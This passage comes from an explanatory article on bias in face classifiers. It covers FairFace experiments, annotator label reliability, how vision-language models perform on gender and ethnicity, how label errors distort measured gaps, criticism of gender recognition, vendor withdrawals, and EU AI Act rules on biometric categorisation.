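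The size of the training set does not explain these differences. Training on only 9,000 FairFace photographs produced a gender gap of 0.6 points, while training on CelebA, which is more than 20 times as large, produced a gap of 12 points in favour of women. Demographic balance does not fully explain the differences either. UTKFace has nearly as many women as men, and Kärkkäinen and Joo list it as balanced by ethnicity, yet it produced a gap of 9 points.

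Part of each gender gap may come from the decision threshold, since the LFWA+ network labelled too many faces "male" and the CelebA network too many "female". A better threshold would probably still leave both networks well below FairFace's accuracy, and large differences between ethnicities would remain. The CelebA network correctly classified 84 per cent of Latino men but only 65 per cent of East Asian men.

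Kärkkäinen and Joo conclude that unbalanced training data are the likely cause of the gender gaps in commercial services. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, that the choice of training data matters a great deal. FairFace differs from the other sets in the source and variety of its pictures as well as its balance. Workers on the same website labelled both FairFace and the test photographs, so the FairFace network may have had an advantage from learning their labelling habits. A direct test of balance would compare FairFace with a deliberately skewed sample of it.

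The experiment also cannot show how much of a gap is due to data and how much to architecture, because the architecture never changed. In Wang and colleagues' test on CelebA, sharing changed the gender gap on "Attractive" by 1.3 points. Changing the training set here changed the gender gap by more than 30 points, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

### What balanced training leaves

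The network trained on all of FairFace still had large gaps in accuracy between groups. It classified gender correctly for 98.5 per cent of Middle Eastern faces and 90.3 per cent of East Asian ones. Kärkkäinen and Joo emphasise that accuracy was almost equal for White and non-White faces, at 96.2 and 95.1 per cent, but the second figure combines groups that differ by 8 points. Gender accuracy also varied by age, at 97.5 per cent for people aged 30 to 49 and 83.3 per cent for children under 10.

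The gaps were much wider when the network classified ethnicity. It gave the expected label to 93 per cent of White faces, 82 per cent of Black faces, 38 per cent of Southeast Asian faces and 25 per cent of Latino faces. Equal numbers of photographs do not make groups equally easy to tell apart. If many Latino faces are hard for the network to distinguish from White, Indian or Middle Eastern ones, adding more photographs of every group may not help much.

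The choice of categories therefore affects the result. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested the FairFace classifier on portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The classifier was about 90 per cent accurate for ethnicity, using four categories, and 97 per cent accurate for gender.

Some gaps arise when a program detects faces, before it classifies them. The 2021 version of Kärkkäinen and Joo's paper describes an August 2019 test of commercial gender classifiers on 7,476 FairFace photographs of adults. IBM's program was right for 76 per cent of Black women, and the lowest figure for Face++ was 77 per cent, for Indian women. Microsoft's program found no face in about a fifth of the photographs, and it missed men more often than women. If those misses count as errors, its accuracy for White faces was 82.2 per cent for women and 77.7 per cent for men. Excluding them reverses the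 gap, with accuracy of 97.3 per cent for women and 99.8 per cent for men.

### Asking a general model about a face

Researchers have also tested vision-language models, which link pictures with text and can classify gender or ethnicity without special training for those tasks. One such model, CLIP, scores how well a written description matches a picture. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) tested fine-tuned versions of CLIP on FairFace, with gender as the task. The overall AUC was above 98 per cent for every version, but it was about 95 per cent for Black faces and 99.8 per cent for White ones. One version was trained for fairness across both age and ethnicity, but the versions without the age training did about as well or better in every age group.

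Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested nine small open models on 1,988 FairFace photographs, 142 for each combination of gender and ethnicity. They gave each model two versions of every photograph, one cropped tightly to the face and one that included hair, clothes and some background. The table shows the gender classification results for six of the nine models.

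| Gender accuracy, women / men (%) | Tight crop | Loose crop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94.7 / 91.5 | 98.4 / 95.4 |
| InternVL2.5 | 93.1 / 94.1 | 95.9 / 97.6 |
| Dream-VL | 92.8 / 95.4 | 97.3 / 97.1 |
| LaViDa-Dream | 96.7 / 83.2 | 98.0 / 92.2 |
| LLaDA-V | 73.1 / 94.0 | 97.0 / 94.5 |
| MMaDA | 68.5 / 91.9 | 94.0 / 93.9 |

MMaDA's 23-point gap vanished with the loose crop, although the model and the people in the photographs were the same. Atabuzzaman and Thomas suggest that, without context, some of these models capture too little of what distinguishes women's faces. The models may also rely on hair and clothes, in which case the even results on loose crops could hide errors for women with short hair or men with long hair. The study did not measure these errors.

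Ethnicity was again the harder task. The most accurate model, InternVL2.5 with the loose crop, gave the expected label to 92 per cent of East Asian faces, 54 per cent of Latino faces and 42 per cent of Southeast Asian faces. With the tight crop, MMaDA got none of the Latino or Southeast Asian faces right.

Comparing two of the models, LaViDa-Dream and LaViDa-LLaDA, nearly separates the effect of architecture from that of data. They have the same image-reading component and training procedure but start from different language models. With the tight crop, LaViDa-Dream was right for 25 per cent of Indian faces and LaViDa-LLaDA for 64 per cent. The choice of language model clearly affects the errors, but the two language models were also trained on different text, so the cause could still be data.

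These models are small, and a larger commercial one did much better in another study. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) compared Google's Gemini with versions of the open models Phi, Qwen and Gemma, using 120 pictures per group. All four classified gender well, though three were 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate for men. In naming skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, the three open models were right for at most 5 per cent of people with the two darkest types, even though an answer one step off counted as correct. Gemini was right for at least 78 per cent of people of each type. Similar accuracy for women and men therefore doesn't guarantee even results on other tasks.

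### What the labels record

All the FairFace results measure agreement with labels that record how a face looked to strangers. Kärkkäinen and Joo showed each face to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each worker chose one of two genders, an age group and an ethnicity.

1. If at least two of the three workers agreed, their answer became the label.
2. If all three disagreed, three new workers judged the face. If they did not agree either, the researchers discarded the photograph.
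3. The researchers trained a network on these labels and ran it on the same photographs. Where its answer differed from the label, they checked the photograph by hand.

The first rule cannot filter out doubtful gender labels, because at least two of any three people choosing between two answers will agree. For ethnicity, which has seven choices, at least two of three workers guessing at random would agree 39 per cent of the time. After a second round under the same rule, about 63 per cent of randomly labelled faces would have a label. Real workers do better than random guessing, but the paper gives no agreement rate, so the reliability of the labels is unknown. The third step also misses errors when the network had learned the same mistake as the workers.

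Haiyu Wu and colleagues had two people independently label the same CelebA faces. The two agreed at least 95 per cent of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes, and their agreement on "High Cheekbones", "Pointy Nose" and "Oval Face" was little better than chance. Fairness results on such attributes are hard to interpret because there may be no stable answer for the network to learn.

The ethnicity categories involve judgement too. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from US census categories, split some of them, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few photographs. They acknowledge that many people regard Latino as an ethnicity rather than a race, but argue that annotators can judge it from appearance. Their network was 25 per cent accurate on Latino faces, which is a reason to doubt that argument.

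They also defend using ethnicity instead of skin colour, which Buolamwini and Gebru used in *Gender Shades*. Measured skin colour changes with the lighting, varies widely within each group, and hardly separates East Asian from White faces. In the commercial test, Amazon's program was more accurate on Indian faces than on White ones, although the Indian faces were darker. This shows that skin colour alone does not predict errors, but the seven appearance-based categories also have problems.

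Atabuzzaman and Thomas accept that FairFace's Latino and Southeast Asian labels are ambiguous, but argue that this cannot explain the failures, because different models make different mistakes. LaViDa-Dream labelled 63 per cent of Latino faces East Asian, while LaViDa-LLaDA most often chose Indian or White. The argument is weaker for Southeast Asian faces, because three of the four models they examined in detail most often labelled these faces East Asian. On Latino faces, the three best models all scored between 52 and 54 per cent with the loose crop. This could be a coincidence, or the labels could limit how well any model can score.

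### How wrong labels change a gap

Label errors can create a gap when they are more common in one group. Suppose a smile classifier is right for 90 per cent of faces in groups A and B, but the test labels are wrong for 2 per cent of group A and 12 per cent of group B. If the label errors are unrelated to the network's errors, a face counts as correct when the network and the label are both right or both wrong. With $a$ for the true accuracy and $e$ for the share of wrong labels,

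$$\text{measured accuracy}=a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

This gives 88.4 per cent for group A and 80.4 per cent for group B, an apparent gap of 8 points where none exists.

Label errors can also hide a gap. If the network learned from the same annotators and reproduces all their labels, including the wrong ones, it scores 100 per cent in both groups. But it is right for only 98 per cent of group A and 88 per cent of group B, so the test misses a 10-point gap. A larger test set would not correct either result.

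In these examples the wrong labels concern the task. Wrong labels for the protected attribute mix the groups, which usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose the true accuracy is 95 per cent for group A and 85 per cent for group B. If 10 per cent of the people labelled A belong to B, and 20 per cent of those labelled B belong to A, the measured accuracies are

$$0.9\times95+0.1\times85=94,\qquad 0.8\times85+0.2\times95=87$$

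The 10-point gap shrinks to 7, assuming the mislabelled people are typical of the group they belong to. The same problem affects audits that use a classifier to sort people into groups.

### Harm without unequal errors

Some critics object to classifying people by gender or ethnicity even when error rates are equal across groups. Os Keyes, a researcher on gender and technology, argued in 2018 that automatic gender recognition treats gender as binary, fixed and visible. Such a program cannot classify a non-binary person correctly, and it may contradict a transgender person's own account of their gender. In 2021, the campaign groups Access Now and All Out called for an EU ban on automatic recognition of gender and sexual orientation.

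Fairness measures calculated from annotators' labels cannot address this objection. If the annotators labelled a transgender woman "male" and the network does the same, the test counts the network's label as correct. With ethnicity, higher accuracy can even increase the harm, because a camera system that singles out a minority works better when it makes fewer mistakes.

The main reply is that testers cannot find a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to which group. The audits of commercial gender classifiers needed labels for both gender and skin type. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* used the FairFace classifier to study the faces produced by eight image generators. Those faces are not of real people, so they can only be labelled by appearance.

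This reply justifies group labels in a test set, but not a product that labels every passer-by. For photographs of real people, testers can also ask the people how they identify. Perceived ethnicity may be more useful for finding visual features that lead a network to make errors, while self-reported identity lets testers check whether the program fails people who belong to a group but do not look as annotators expect.

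### Products without gender or ethnicity labels

Kärkkäinen and Joo say that most commercial providers had stopped offering ethnicity classifiers by 2019. They link this to public failures, such as Google Photos labelling Black people as gorillas.

Google told developers in February 2020 that its Cloud Vision service would no longer return gender labels, because a person's gender cannot be inferred from appearance. In June 2020, IBM's chief executive told members of the US Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the functions of its Face service that inferred gender, age, emotion, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. It said that access to such predictions could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Existing customers had until June 2023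 to stop using these functions.

Amazon kept gender prediction in Rekognition, with male and female as the only labels. Its documentation warns that the prediction describes the appearance of a face in one image, not the person's gender identity.

Two of the three companies in the original *Gender Shades* audit stopped selling the gender classification it tested. But anyone can now ask a free vision-language model to classify a face by gender. In Atabuzzaman and Thomas's test, the six diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked words, gave a valid gender or ethnicity label for every photograph.

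### What EU law allows

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) treats a product that infers a person's ethnicity differently from a dataset with ethnicity labels. *Article 5* bans systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their race (the Act's word), political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include gender or age. A company in the EU therefore could not sell a version of the 2018 network by Das and colleagues that told shops each customer's ethnicity, but this ban would not stop the company from selling a version that predicted only gender and age.

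The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of photographs. Recital 30, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. Researchers who label the ethnicity of faces in a lawfully acquired test set to look for gaps between groups should therefore be outside the ban.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) limit the EU AI Act's ban on some biometric categorisation to the characteristics listed in the Act, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only to systems that meet five conditions at once, which include categorising individuals and using their biometric data to do so. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in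 *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment. By early 2026, authorities had announced no enforcement of any of the Act's bans, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Systems that the ban does not cover may still count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists legally permitted biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes" but does not name the attributes. Age and sex are protected characteristics in EU equality law, which suggests that classifiers for them may belong in this category, but the wording is open to dispute. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and take steps to prevent and correct it.

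Checking for bias may require sensitive data. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin but not gender or age. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, allows exceptions in a new Article 4a. This article replaces Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems, and extends the permission to companies that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. A developer of a smile detector can now rely on this exception if the bias could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

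To use sensitive data to check for and correct bias, the developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must record why it needed the sensitive data, keep it secure, control and document who has access, and not pass it to anyone else. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits such bias checks but does not require them.

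The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026. The dates now stand as follows.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring race and the other listed traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias (Article 4a) | 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk rules for biometric categorisation | 2 December 2027 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

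Other high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly after that date.

The ban may also affect some of the fairness methods described earlier. The selective experts of Tan and colleagues and the score correction of Hu, Ratz and Charpentier need each person's group whenever the program runs. A program that inferred ethnicity from the face for this purpose would be inferring an individual's race, and Article 5 makes no express exception for doing so to equalise error rates. Methods that use ethnicity labels only during training seem safer, because the finished program does not have to assign anyone to an ethnic group.
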